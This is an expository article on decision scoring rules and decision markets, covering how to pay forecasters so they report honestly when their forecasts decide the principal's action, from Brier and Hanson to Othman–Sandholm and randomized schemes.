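# Decision scoring rules that pay experts according to the principal's own utility

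## Paying for accurate forecasts, and what changes when the forecast decides the action

A decision scoring rule is a formula for paying an adviser whose forecast determines what the person asking for it will do. For example, a company choosing between two projects may ask a consultant how each would turn out, pursue the one that looks better, and pay the consultant once the result is in. The theory belongs to economics and computer science, and grew out of older statistical work on how to reward weather forecasters and other professionals who state probabilities. Its main results, which date from 2010 to 2021, concern which formulas give a single adviser a real reason to tell the truth. Those formulas tie the adviser's pay to how well things go for the client. Since 2023 researchers have applied the same results to AI systems trained to predict, because someone may also act on such a system's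 forecast, and its reward may depend on what happens next.

The principal is the person who must choose an action. Each action leads to one of several outcomes, and each outcome has a utility, a number that measures how good it is for her. The expected utility of an action is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. She does not know these probabilities, so she consults an expert. He has beliefs about what each action would lead to, and he wants to maximize his expected payment. His report need not match his beliefs. She then follows the best-action rule, which is to take the action with the highest expected utility according to the report.

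In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe two restrictions that make it hard to pay for accurate forecasts when the forecast decides the action. The payment can depend on the report and on what happens after the decision, but not on what would have happened under a different action. The principal also will not commit to choosing at random, because once she has the report she wants to take the action that looks best.

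The following example applies throughout. Action A yields a utility of 100 or 0 with equal chance, so its expected utility is 50. Action B yields 40 for certain. The principal would do better with A, but only the expert knows any of this. He has no preference of his own between the two actions, so any bias in his report must come from the way she pays him.

### Scoring a forecast that changes nothing

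Suppose first that the principal has already committed to A and only wants to know how likely the good outcome is. A scoring rule takes the forecast and the outcome and returns a payment. The rule is proper if an honest report maximizes the expert's expected payment, and strictly proper if no other report pays as much in expectation. A rule that is proper but not strictly proper can be useless. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flat $5 fee, which pays the expert the same amount whatever he reports.

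An expert who is paid the probability he gave to whatever happened has an incentive to exaggerate, so this natural-seeming rule is not proper. Suppose he believes the chance of success is 70%. He expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 if he reports that belief, but 0.70 if he claims to be certain of success.

The quadratic score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, removes that temptation by subtracting a charge for confidence:

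S(p, ω) = 2p(ω) − Σ p(ω′)²

Here p is the reported forecast, p(ω) is the reported probability of the outcome ω that occurred, and the sum is over all possible outcomes ω′. For an expert who believes A's two outcomes are equally likely, the payments are as follows.

| Reported chance of 100 | Payment if 100 occurs | Payment if 0 occurs | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
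| 60% | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.92 | −0.28 | 0.32 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |

Reports equally far below 50% lose the same amounts. Whatever the expert believes, an honest report maximizes his expected payment. If he believes q and reports p, his expected payment is 2Σ p(ω)q(ω) − Σ p(ω)², and completing the square turns this into Σ q(ω)² − Σ (p(ω) − q(ω))². His report affects only the second term, which is the squared distance between his report and his belief and is zero only when he is honest. In the 80% row, the squared distance is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, which is the gap between 0.50 and 0.32.

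### The convex form

The quadratic score is one member of a large family, and statisticians have a complete description of the family. *Proper scoring rules for estimation*, a 2025 review of the subject, traces the description to McCarthy in 1956, for forecasts over finitely many outcomes. Savage gave a well-known version in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, proved a general and simpler one, which reached its journal form in 2007. Setting aside some technicalities about infinite payments, a scoring rule is proper exactly when it has the form

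S(p, ω) = G(p) + G′(p) · (e_ω − p)

where G is a convex function of the forecast (one whose graph never bulges upward), G′(p) is its slope at p, and e_ω is the forecast that puts all its probability on ω. The dot means: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up. At a kink, where G has no single slope, any slope whose line stays below the graph will do. Strictly proper rules correspond to strictly convex G, meaning that the graph has no straight stretches.

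With two outcomes, G can be drawn as a convex curve, one that sags in the middle, with the probability of success on the horizontal axis from 0 to 1. By reporting p, the expert chooses the straight line tangent to the curve at p. He receives the line's height at the right-hand edge if the project succeeds and its height at the left-hand edge if it fails. If he believes the probability of success is q, his expected payment is therefore the line's height at q. A tangent to a convex curve never rises above the curve, so he can expect at most the curve's own height at q, which he gets by reporting q.

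The converse also holds, as *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets* (Wang and Yu, 2026) shows in a few lines. Under any scoring rule, the expert's expected payment from each possible report is a straight line when plotted against his true belief. If the rule is proper, honesty always gives him the highest of these payments, so his expected payment from honest reporting follows the upper edge of the lines. That edge is a convex curve, which is G.

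So G(q) is the honest expected payment, meaning what an expert with belief q expects to earn by telling the truth. For the quadratic score, it equals the sum of the squared probabilities, which is 0.5 at even odds and 1 at certainty. An expert who knows more expects to earn more, and this is good when the question is fixed. Suppose an expert who thinks the odds are even could find out in advance how A would turn out. His honest expected payment would rise from 0.5 to 1, so he would be willing to spend up to 0.5 on the investigation. Wang and Yu measure how strongly a rule rewards effort by this gap, the average of G after learning minus G before.

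### When the forecast picks the action

When the principal can again choose between the two actions, the expert must forecast the outcome of each. Chen and colleagues arrange these forecasts as a table with one row of probabilities per action. The principal takes the action that looks better in the table and observes its outcome, so she can score only that action's row.

Suppose she applies the quadratic score to that row. If the expert is honest, she takes A, and he expects to be paid 0.5. If he instead describes B correctly but says that A has only a 30% chance of yielding 100, A's expected utility appears to be 30, so she takes B. The outcome is 40, as he predicted, and he is paid 1. His lie doubles his expected pay and lowers her expected utility by 10. Any figure below 40% for A would have had the same effect, and nobody will ever check it because she doesn't take A.

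The forecast that earned him the money was true. The quadratic score still gives the expert a reason to be accurate about whichever action the principal ends up taking. But he now influences which action she takes, and he prefers one whose outcome is easy to predict. If he did the same thing in a hundred similar decisions, all hundred forecasts would be perfect, and she couldn't tell from his track record that anything was wrong.

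An expert can much more than double his expected pay by steering the principal to a worse action. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a choice between a best action with m equally likely outcomes and a bad action with a certain outcome. The honest expected payment is 1/m for the good action and 1 for the bad one, so with ten outcomes the expert multiplies his expected pay by ten if he gets the bad action chosen. His gain also doesn't depend on how much the principal loses. If B were worth a certain 1 instead of 40, the expert would have to report A's chance of success as below 1%, and the principal would lose 49 units instead of 10, but the expert would still gain 0.5.

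Other standard scores have the same defect. Under the logarithmic score, which pays the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the honest expected payment is about −0.69 for A and 0 for B. Under the spherical score, which divides that probability by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities, it is about 0.71 for A and 1 for B. Scaling up the payments doesn't help, since it multiplies both sides of the comparison. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper scoring rule fails to produce truthful reports here because the principal makes only one decision and so can sample only one of the conditional distributions.

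### Hanson's conditional markets

Before 2010, the best-known proposal for buying forecasts to guide decisions came from the economist Robin Hanson, and it used bets that are called off under certain conditions. *Policy Markets* (Hanson, 1996) gives the example of bets on whether the United States would go to war, all called off if Bill Clinton lost the coming election. The price of these bets would estimate the chance of war under Clinton. A second set, called off if Clinton won, would estimate the chance of war without him, and a voter could compare the two. By 1999 Hanson was calling these decision markets. His slides for a talk that October, *Decision Markets* (Hanson, 1999), extend the method to crime with and without gun control and to a company's share price with and without its current chief executive.

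Traders in a decision market get their money back when a bet is void, so they seem to lose nothing by pricing every option honestly. Hanson expected these markets to produce "neutral expert estimates" on questions where people distrust the pundits.

Hanson's slides warn of trouble when the timing of the decision is uncertain and when the person deciding knows more than the traders. He later called the underlying problem decision selection bias, and *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* illustrates it with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Shortly before the markets close, everyone will learn which kind B is, and the organizer will then flip the coin with the higher price. Early traders realize that a bet on B will stand only if B always lands heads, so they bid its price far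 above 59 cents. Hanson's remedies are to announce the timing of decisions clearly and to let insiders trade. These are sensible when traders are guessing at a decision that someone else will make, but they don't address a trader who can bring the decision about.

In an example of this from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in solar or wind power, whichever is likelier to make a profit according to the market's forecasts. The organizer runs a separate market for each option and voids the market for the option the company rejects. Each trader revises the current forecast and receives the quadratic score of his own forecast minus the score of the previous one, so he profits only by improving on it. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3.

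If he says so, the company picks wind. He earns nothing, because he has added nothing to the wind forecast and the market for solar, where he could contribute, is void. If he corrects the solar figure to 1/3 but also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, his correction counts, and he expects to earn 2/9. The company then has a 1/3 chance of profit instead of 2/5.

This trader steers the company towards the action the market was most wrong about, whereas the expert in the example of A and B steered the principal towards the action that was easiest to predict. Neither of them cares which action is better.

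Chen and colleagues write that Hanson proposed decision markets without analysing their incentives, and that Othman and Sandholm were the first to notice the incentive problem, in 2010, for a single expert. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes Othman and Sandholm's work as the first explicit and formal treatment of a principal who makes decisions based on expert forecasts. In *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson still ranks decision markets first among his proposals for expected impact, and reports that organizations have begun to try them only in the last few years.

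### What a neutral reporter would be

Most people want an adviser to give the neutral estimates that Hanson hoped for. A neutral reporter is a forecaster whose expected payment for reporting honestly is the same whichever action the principal takes. The definition concerns only pay. A scrupulous consultant may well tell the truth against his own interest, but a principal who counts on this is relying on the consultant's character rather than the contract.

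By this definition, the expert under the quadratic score is not neutral, since honesty earns him 0.5 if the principal takes A and 1 if she takes B. An expert on a flat fee of $5 is neutral, but he has no reason to think hard about the question or to report what he thinks. The difficulty is to keep the expert neutral while giving him a real incentive to be honest, when the principal is going to act on his report. For a principal who follows the best-action rule, Othman and Sandholm's 2010 theorems already suggest that this is impossible, because they require an honest expert to expect a higher payment when the chosen action is better.

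## 2010: honest experts must expect more when the chosen action is better

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Othman and Sandholm studied the simplest form of the problem, in which every action ends in success or failure. The expert knows the principal's decision rule in advance and reports a chance of success for each action. The principal then chooses an action using that rule, which is deterministic, and pays the expert after seeing the outcome.

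The running example fits this set-up if action B succeeds 40% of the time instead of yielding 40 for certain. Action A still succeeds half the time. Success is worth 100 to the principal and failure 0, so the expected utilities are still 50 for A and 40 for B. With only two outcomes, the action most likely to succeed also has the highest expected utility, so under the best-action rule the principal takes the action with the highest reported chance of success.

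### No payment strictly rewards honesty about every action

The principal would like the expert to lose money by misreporting any of his probabilities. Theorem 1 in the 2010 paper shows that this is impossible if the principal chooses an action deterministically.

Suppose two experts both believe that A succeeds 50% of the time, but the first gives B a 40% chance and the second gives it 30%. The principal takes A whether an expert reports 50% and 40% or 50% and 30%. Let x be the payment an expert expects from the first report, and y the payment he expects from the second. Both experts expect the same x and y, because they agree about A and only A's outcome will be seen. Honesty is strictly better for the first expert only if x > y, and for the second only if y > x, so no payment can strictly reward honesty for both.

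The argument applies to any deterministic rule, not only the best-action rule. There are infinitely many possible reports and only finitely many actions, so some pair of reports will differ only about actions that the principal doesn't take. The intuition, according to Chen and colleagues, is that experts have no incentive to be accurate about actions that the principal never tests.

If she only requires the payment to be proper, the two inequalities become x ≥ y and y ≥ x, so x = y. As long as she takes A, the expert's beliefs about B can't affect his expected payment from an honest report. She therefore loses little by letting the payment depend only on p, the reported chance of success for the action she takes. The expert receives f(p) if that action succeeds and g(p) if it fails.

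### Settling for honesty about the chosen action

Othman and Sandholm therefore aim for a weaker property, which they call quasi-strict properness. The expert must never gain by lying, and he must lose if he misstates the chance that the principal's chosen action will succeed. He need not lose if he misstates the chances for the other actions.

The principal gives up very little by accepting this, because she wants to take the best action and know what to expect from it. If A is best and the expert says so, she isn't harmed when he reports 10% for B but believes 40%.

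*Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) corrected a flaw in the original definition. Suppose the expert believes that two actions each have a 50% chance of success, but he reports 40% for the first and 50% for the second. The principal takes the second action, which the expert reported honestly, so he earns what he would have earned by being honest about both. The lie is harmless, but the 2010 definition required it to lower his expected payment, so even Othman and Sandholm's own payment rule failed to satisfy it. Chen and Kash's definition requires a lower expected payment only when the expert lies about an action that his report leads the principal to take.

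### What the expert must expect when the principal switches

Suppose the expert's beliefs change gradually and he reports them honestly. At some point the principal switches from action A to action B. By Theorem 2, the expert must expect the same payment from either action at this point.

If the expert's expected payment at the switching point were 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, an expert whose beliefs lay just on A's side could misreport slightly so that the principal chose B. His forecast for B would be almost exactly right, so he would lose almost nothing for inaccuracy and gain about 0.1. To remove this incentive, the expected payments for A and B must be equal at the switching point.

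This blocks a remedy that might seem natural, which is to pay a supplement whenever the principal takes the action that is harder to predict. Under the best-action rule she switches wherever the two chances are equal, whether both are 30% or both are 60%. An honest expert must therefore expect the same from A as from B at every level of p, and a supplement attached to one of them would break the tie in its favor. All the actions have to share a single curve h(p), the honest expected payment when the chosen action has chance p of success:

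h(p) = p f(p) + (1 − p) g(p)

### Honest pay must rise with the chance of success

Theorem 5 shows that this curve, h, must be strictly increasing if the principal follows the best-action rule. That is, an honest expert must expect a higher payment when the action the principal takes is more likely to succeed.

Suppose the expert believes that A has chance r and B has a lower chance q. If he is honest, the principal takes A and he expects h(r). If he instead claims that A's chance is below q but tells the truth about B, she takes B and he expects h(q). The lie must not raise his expected payment, so h(q) is at most h(r). This holds for any q below r, so h never falls as p rises.

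The expert has a strict incentive to be honest about the action she takes, so for that action f and g form an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, the expected payment for an honest report is strictly convex, so its curve has no level stretches. Since the curve also never falls, it must rise throughout.

Honest pay must rise with the chance of success only because the principal takes the action most likely to succeed. If she took the action most likely to fail, honest pay would have to rise with the chance of failure. Chen and Kash show that the same method yields quasi-strictly proper payments for other deterministic decision rules. For a principal who takes the action whose chance of success is furthest from 50%, they suggest the curve h(p) = (p − 0.5)². With two outcomes, the quadratic score's honest expected payment is p² + (1 − p)², which equals 2(p − 0.5)² + 0.5,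 the same curve scaled and shifted. The quadratic score would therefore work if the principal wanted the most predictable action, but it fails when she wants the best one.

That example also qualifies another of the 2010 results. According to Chen and Kash, Othman and Sandholm show that a deterministic rule can have a quasi-strictly proper payment only if it switches between actions where their probabilities are equal. But a principal who looks for the chance furthest from 50% switches between actions with chances of 20% and 80%, and her expert can still have a strict incentive to be honest about the action she takes. In general, the expert's expected payment must be the same for both actions at the switching point. This implies equal probabilities only if his expected payment for an honest report always rises, or always falls, with p.

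### Why no symmetric score works

A symmetric scoring rule treats the two outcomes alike: an expert who gave 80% to what happened gets the same payment whether it was a success or a failure. In symbols, f(p) = g(1 − p). The honest expected payment is then

h(1 − p) = (1 − p) f(1 − p) + p g(1 − p) = (1 − p) g(p) + p f(p) = h(p)

Under a symmetric scoring rule, an honest expert expects the same pay whether the chosen action succeeds 20% or 80% of the time. By Theorem 5, the expert must expect more from the 80% action, so no symmetric rule is quasi-strictly proper for a principal who follows the best-action rule (Theorem 6). *Beyond Self-Resolution*, a 2026 paper on paying for advice given in ordinary language, cites this result as a limit on what a principal can achieve when she follows advice deterministically and sees only the chosen action's outcome.

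The theorem covers the scores that people ordinarily use. *Evaluating Probabilities*, an earlier paper that develops asymmetric alternatives, observes that the rules found in the literature and in practice are always symmetric, meaning that a well-calibrated forecaster's expected score is lowest at a probability of one half. If every action is more likely than not to succeed, an honest expert's expected pay rises with the chance of success, so the expert has no reason to steer the principal away from the best action. But if every action is more likely to fail, the expert expects the most pay when the principal takes the worst one. Moving the low point doesn't fix this, because below it the expert still expects more pay from a worse action.

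Othman and Sandholm's own example uses the logarithmic score. The first action succeeds with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.25. Their figures fit a payment of 1 plus the base-10 logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to what happened. If he is honest, the principal takes the first action, and he expects 1 + log 0.5, or about 0.70. Suppose that he instead gives the first action a 20% chance and tells the truth about the second, as in the retelling by Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*. She takes the second action, and he expects

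1 + 0.25 log 0.25 + 0.75 log 0.75 ≈ 0.756

The expert gains less than 0.06 by lying, and the principal's chance of success falls by half. With natural logarithms and without the added 1, the payment is −0.69 for honesty and −0.56 for the lie, so the expert still earns more by lying.

An asymmetric rule requires the principal to state her preferences over all the outcomes, while a symmetric rule can be applied without ranking them. With two outcomes, she only has to say which one counts as success, but Hudson explains that the requirement matters more in general. Hudson considers it a serious obstacle when the expert is an AI system, because people find it hard to specify what they value.

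### The payments that do work

Othman and Sandholm also describe which smooth payments achieve quasi-strict properness. Suppose the expert believes that the chosen action succeeds with probability p and reports r. He expects p f(r) + (1 − p) g(r). For honesty to be best, a small change in the report must make no difference at r = p, so

p f′(p) + (1 − p) g′(p) = 0, which gives f′(p)/g′(p) = (p − 1)/p

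Here f′ and g′ are the rates at which the two payments change with the report. The same equation yields the slope of the honest expected payment. Differentiating h gives f(p) − g(p) plus the expression that has just been set to zero, so

h′(p) = f(p) − g(p)

The slope of h is therefore the difference between the expert's payments for success and for failure. For h to rise, success must pay more than failure whatever he has reported. The two conditions in the 2010 characterization are that f is greater than g everywhere and that f′/g′ = (p − 1)/p.

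As stated, the conditions are not quite enough to guarantee honesty. Take f(p) = 2 + (1 − p)² and g(p) = p². Success always pays more than failure, and the ratio of the slopes is correct. Yet an expert who believes the chance is 50% expects 1.25 if he says so and 1.50 if he reports either 0% or 100%. The honest report is his worst, which the conditions allow because the required ratio of slopes can hold at a minimum of his expected payment as well as at a maximum. Chen and Kash point out that Othman and Sandholm's proof relies on an unstated condition on the second derivatives. Oesterheld and Conitzer identify the missing requirement as the payment for success increasing with the reported chance of success. For smooth payments the two corrections are nearly equivalent, since both ensure that the honest report maximizes the expert's expected payment.

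The rule that Othman and Sandholm propose meets all of these requirements:

f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² and g(p) = −p²

Expanding f gives 2p − p², so the payment is 2p if the action succeeds and nothing if it fails, minus a charge of p² in either case. An expert who believes q and reports p expects 2pq − p², which equals q² − (p − q)². He loses the square of his error, as he would under the quadratic score, and if he is honest he expects q². That rises with q. (At a report of exactly zero, success and failure pay the same, but this single point does no harm.)

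For the expert who believes that A succeeds 50% of the time and B 40%, the payments are as follows.

| Reported chances for A and B | Action taken | Payment on success | Payment on failure | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40% (honest) | A | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 50%, 0% | A | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70%, 40% | A | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.21 |
| 30%, 40% | B | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50%, 60% | B | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.12 |

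In the second row, the expert lies about B without consequence, which quasi-strict properness allows. In the fourth, he understates A's prospects to get B chosen. This lie would have raised his expected pay from 0.50 to 0.52 under the quadratic score, but here it lowers his expected pay from 0.25 to 0.16.

The third and fifth rows show that a payment that favors success doesn't encourage the expert to overstate the chance of success. Claiming a higher chance raises what he receives on success, but it also raises the charge of p², and once the claim exceeds his honest estimate, the charge rises faster than the expected reward. He therefore expects to earn more when the prospects are better, but not by exaggerating them.

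Chen and Kash observe that this rule is a variant of the quadratic score. It equals half the quadratic score, minus one half, plus a bonus of 1 for success. The subtraction doesn't change the expert's incentives, so the bonus alone fixes the problem. Without it, the expert's expected pay for an honest report falls as p rises from 0 to 0.5, and a bonus of 1 is just large enough to make it rise instead. With a bonus of 0.5, expected pay would still fall until p reached 0.25, and an expert facing one action with a 25% chance of success and another with no chance would recommend the one with no chance. A bonus larger than 1 also works, and gives the expert a stronger reason to recommend the best action.

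The logarithmic score is harder to repair this way. When the chance of success is low, an honest expert's expected payment falls as that chance rises. This fall gets steeper without limit the closer the chance is to zero, so no fixed bonus is enough for every case. With natural logarithms, a bonus of 3 corrects the expert's incentives only among actions whose chance of success is above about 5%.

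These results concern a single expert. In the same paper, Othman and Sandholm show that the results don't carry over to a market with many traders under the best-action rule.

### Neutrality and the flat fee

Under Othman and Sandholm's rule, the expert has a stake in which action the principal takes. He expects a payment of 0.25 if she takes A and 0.16 if she takes B, and he would like her to have even better options. Every payment rule that gives him a strict incentive to be honest about the chosen action also gives him a stake in how good that action is, as long as she follows the best-action rule.

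A strict incentive for honesty prevents the expert from being neutral between actions. His expected pay for honest reports is a strictly convex function of the chance of success, so it can't stay constant as that chance changes. Because the principal takes the action he reports as best, he has a reason to mislead her unless he expects more pay when she takes a better action.

A flat fee is the only proper payment to which neither fact applies. If the expert is neutral, h is a horizontal line. The line that gives his expected payment must touch h at his report and never rise above it. When the reported chance is strictly between 0 and 1, only h itself meets both conditions. The expert therefore receives the same fee for success and failure, whatever he reports.

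A payment can also lead the principal to choose the best action without rewarding accuracy. Suppose the expert receives 1 if the chosen action succeeds and nothing if it fails. His expected payment is that action's true chance of success, so he wants the principal to take the best action. But many different reports would lead her to take it. If he tells her that A succeeds 90% of the time and B 10%, she takes A, and he expects 0.50, A's true chance of success, just as he would if he told the truth. She therefore learns which action is best but can't rely on the reported probabilities.

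The table compares the honest expected payments under the four schemes.

| Payment | At chance p | If she takes A (50%) | If she takes B (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Quadratic score | p² + (1 − p)² | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Lump sum of 1 for success | p | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Othman and Sandholm's rule | p² | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Suppose we plot an honest expert's expected payment against the chance of success. The curve must rise for him to recommend the best action, and it must be convex for him to report the chance truthfully. The lump sum gives a rising straight line, while the quadratic score gives a convex curve that falls over half of its range. Othman and Sandholm's rule meets both conditions, and Oesterheld and Conitzer later interpreted payments of this kind as a sale of shares in the principal's project.

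How much the principal pays for the extra information depends on whether she needs it. If she only has to pick between A and B, the lump sum is enough. If she must also decide how much money to set aside in case A fails, she needs the probability of failure, and the expert must face a penalty for getting it wrong.

As Oesterheld and Conitzer note, the average of a quantity that can take only two values determines its whole distribution. In the two-outcome case, once the expert has revealed that A's expected utility is 50, the principal can therefore work out that A succeeds half the time. With three or more outcomes, an expected utility of 50 might come from a gamble between 0 and 100 or from a safe middling result, and a principal may want to know which.

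## 2011 to 2014: choosing at random, or asking only for a recommendation

Othman and Sandholm's principal always takes the action that looks best, and she asks the expert for a forecast about every action. Chen, Kash and their co-authors relaxed each of these conditions in turn. A principal can reward honesty about all the actions and keep the expert neutral between them if she is willing to choose partly at random. If she wants to take the best action every time, she can ask only for a recommendation, but then she has to pay the expert so that he shares her preferences.

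### Dividing the payment by the probability of the action

Under the quadratic score, the expert can safely lie about an action because his lie ensures that the principal won't try it. She can prevent this by choosing an action at random after reading the report, giving each one a nonzero probability. She then pays the expert an ordinary score for his forecast about the chosen action, divided by that action's probability. If the probability was one in four, he receives four times the ordinary score.

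Othman and Sandholm had left open how to pay an expert when the principal chooses at random. Chen and Kash answered this for a single expert in 2011. That same year, Chen, Kash and colleagues gave the construction for markets with many traders in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. Chen and colleagues combined the two lines of work in their 2014 article.

Let R(a) be the probability with which the principal chooses action a after reading the expert's report. P(a) is the expert's reported forecast for that action, and Q(a, ω) is the probability he actually assigns to outcome ω if she takes a. S is any strictly proper scoring rule. If she draws a and observes ω, she pays him S(P(a), ω)/R(a).

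To find his expected payment, he multiplies each possible payment by its probability. The probability that she draws a and then observes ω is R(a) × Q(a, ω), so he expects

Σ R(a) · Q(a, ω) · S(P(a), ω)/R(a) = Σ Q(a, ω) · S(P(a), ω)

where both sums run over all actions and outcomes. R(a) appears once as the chance of drawing the action and once as the divisor, so it cancels. The right-hand side is what he would expect if she could try every action and pay him the ordinary score for each. Each forecast affects only its own part of the sum, and honesty is the only way to maximize that part. His report still influences which action she is likely to take, but this no longer affects his expected pay.

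Chen and colleagues compare the principal to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded than others, students will neglect the less likely ones. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the mark on the chosen question by the probability of choosing it. A student's expected mark is then the same as if the assistant had graded the whole exam, so students have reason to give every question equal attention.

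The expert doesn't need to know how the principal sets the probabilities. He only has to trust that none of them will be zero and that she will divide by the ones she actually uses. She can even set them after reading his report.

### Which payments work, and why every action needs a chance

The 2014 article describes every combination of decision rule and payment that meets two requirements. The expert's expected payment for a given report must not depend on the probabilities with which the principal chooses, and honesty must be the only report that maximizes it. By Theorem 4.2, a combination meets both requirements exactly when the decision rule has full support, meaning that every action has a positive probability whatever the report, and the payment has the form

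G(P) − G′(P) : P + G′(P)(a, ω)/R(a)

P is now the whole table of forecasts, G is a strictly convex function of that table, and G′(P) is the table of its slopes. The colon means that the two tables are multiplied entry by entry and the products are added. This is the convex form of an ordinary proper scoring rule, except that the principal divides the entry for the action and outcome she observed by R(a). As before, G(Q) is the expected payment for an honest report. The simplest rule in this family divides an ordinary score by the probability R(a).

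Full support is necessary because no payment can strictly reward honesty about an action that the principal will certainly not take. Deterministic rules fail for the same reason.

Theorem 4.3 makes a small exception when a single expert's report determines the probabilities. Some reports may rule out an action completely, as long as each has another report arbitrarily close to it that gives every action a positive probability of being chosen. In an example from Chen and Kash, the principal chooses each action with a probability proportional to its reported chance of success, so she never takes an action that the expert says has no chance of succeeding. If the action she takes succeeds, she pays him twice the sum of all the reported chances. She subtracts the sum of their squares whether it succeeds or fails.

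Suppose the expert believes A succeeds 50% of the time and B 40%. If he is honest, he expects a payment of 0.41. If he claims that B is hopeless, the principal always takes A and never tests the claim, but he expects only 0.25 because the lie reduces his payment when A succeeds from 1.39 to 0.75. Chen and colleagues think such exceptions are unlikely to be useful in practice.

Choosing at random isn't enough if the scores are divided by the wrong probabilities. Chen and Kash consider the same scheme in a market that pays traders for improving on the previous forecast. In their example, the current forecasts are 80% and 70%, and a trader who agrees with both still profits by changing each to 75%. The scheme in effect divides each trader's score by the probabilities that follow from her own report, but the principal chooses using the probabilities that follow from the final report. This mismatch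 gives the trader a reason to influence the principal's choice.

### A and B at odds of 99 to 1

In the original example, A yields 100 or 0 with equal chance and B yields 40 for certain. Suppose the principal takes the action that looks better with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.01, then divides the quadratic score for the action taken by the probability of taking it. Before this division, an honest forecast scores 0.5 on average for A and 1 for B.

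| Case | If she draws A | If she draws B | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report, A looks better | 0.505 (99% chance) | 100 (1% chance) | 1.50 |
| Honest report, B looks better | 50 (1% chance) | 1.01 (99% chance) | 1.50 |
| Expert gives A a 30% chance of yielding 100, so B looks better | 42 on average (1% chance) | 1.01 (99% chance) | 1.42 |

In the middle row, the principal has different tastes and prefers a certain 40 to A's gamble. The expert's beliefs and expected payment are the same. He is a neutral reporter by the definition used here, because an honest report earns him 1.5 on average whichever action it makes her likely to take. The lie in the last row doubled his expected pay under the plain quadratic score, but here it lowers it by 0.08, the squared distance between his reported forecast for A and his real one.

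This neutrality holds only before the draw. Once the principal has fixed the probabilities at 99% and 1%, the expert would much rather she drew B, which pays him 100 instead of about half a unit. She must therefore ensure that he can influence the draw only through his report.

The expert also has as much reason to investigate B as A, even though the principal will almost certainly reject B. His expected payment of 1.5 covers his forecasts about both actions, and it would grow with every action she added to the list.

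### What it costs to choose at random

The example also shows how uneven the payments are. An honest expert receives about 0.505 in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred and 100 in the remaining one. An expert who had been certain that B would yield 0 would get a quadratic score of −1 for B and owe the principal 100 whenever she drew B.

The incentive depends on these rare, large payments. Suppose everyone knows that the principal can't pay more than 10. An honest expert then expects 0.5 from A and 0.1 from B, a total of 0.6. If he instead gives A a 30% chance, which makes B look better, he expects about 1.06, so he again gains by lying. The incentive may also fail if the expert dislikes risk, because the proof assumes that he cares only about his average payment. Elsewhere in the article, Chen and colleagues defend a similar assumption by arguing that the expert's rewards may be fairly small,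 but that is hard to maintain when the principal multiplies them by a hundred.

The principal can make the wrong action as unlikely as she wants, but the largest payment she might owe grows in proportion. Chen and colleagues show in the 2011 paper on markets that this payment has no limit if a decision rule lets an action's probability come arbitrarily close to zero. They suggest that she start from her budget. If the ordinary score never exceeds 1 and she can afford to pay 100, giving each action a probability of at least 0.01 keeps every payment within her budget. She gives every action the lowest probability that her budget allows and adds the remaining probability to the action she prefers. This is the best she can do, because her average payment to the experts doesn't depend on the probabilities.

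She also has to take the worse action sometimes. With A and B, this lowers her expected utility only from 50 to 49.9. But if B would lower her utility by 100,000, a 1% chance of taking it would lower her expected utility by about 1,000 on every such decision. She could reduce the chance to one in a million, but then she would have to be ready to pay the expert a million units whenever she drew B. She can rule out in advance any action she already knows to be disastrous, but not one that she learns is disastrous only from the expert's report.

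Finally, the principal may not keep her promise. Once she has the report, she gains nothing by taking B instead of A, even if the draw picks B. If the expert expects her to take A regardless, he has the same incentive to lie that the random draw was meant to remove, since he expects about 0.505 if he is honest and 1.01 if he makes B look better. He can't easily check on her, because a principal who secretly always takes the best action behaves the same as one who draws honestly 99 times in 100. A public lottery would make checking easier, but it wouldn't make her more willing to carry out a disastrous result.

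Chen and colleagues illustrate this problem with a project manager choosing between two software developers. To get honest forecasts, the manager must be willing to sometimes hire the slower one. They call this "simply not credible behavior" and expect that decision markets will need a more credible design before anyone uses them in practice.

### The randomized scheme in use

A promise to choose at random is easier to believe when a wrong choice does little harm. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used the scheme to choose which of 41 published social science experiments to repeat. The 162 traders bet on whether each result would hold up. The researchers repeated the 12 experiments with the highest final prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random from the 17 in the middle. They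 divided each payoff by the experiment's chance of being selected. For the middle group that chance was 2 in 17, so a correct bet on one of the two picked at random paid 8.5 times as much.

The original finding held up in 83% of the experiments with the highest prices and 33% of those with the lowest, so the prices were informative. But all the traders faced the same payment scheme, so the result doesn't show how much the random element contributed to their honesty. The random element also required only two additional replications, whereas a company that draws the wrong project has to give up a better one.

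Traders are more used to buying and selling than to stating probabilities, so Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, turned the scheme into a market for securities. Each security pays out only if the principal takes a particular action and a particular outcome follows. The payout is one divided by the probability of the action. A trader who moves the prices to match his beliefs expects the same profit as from reporting them under the scoring scheme.

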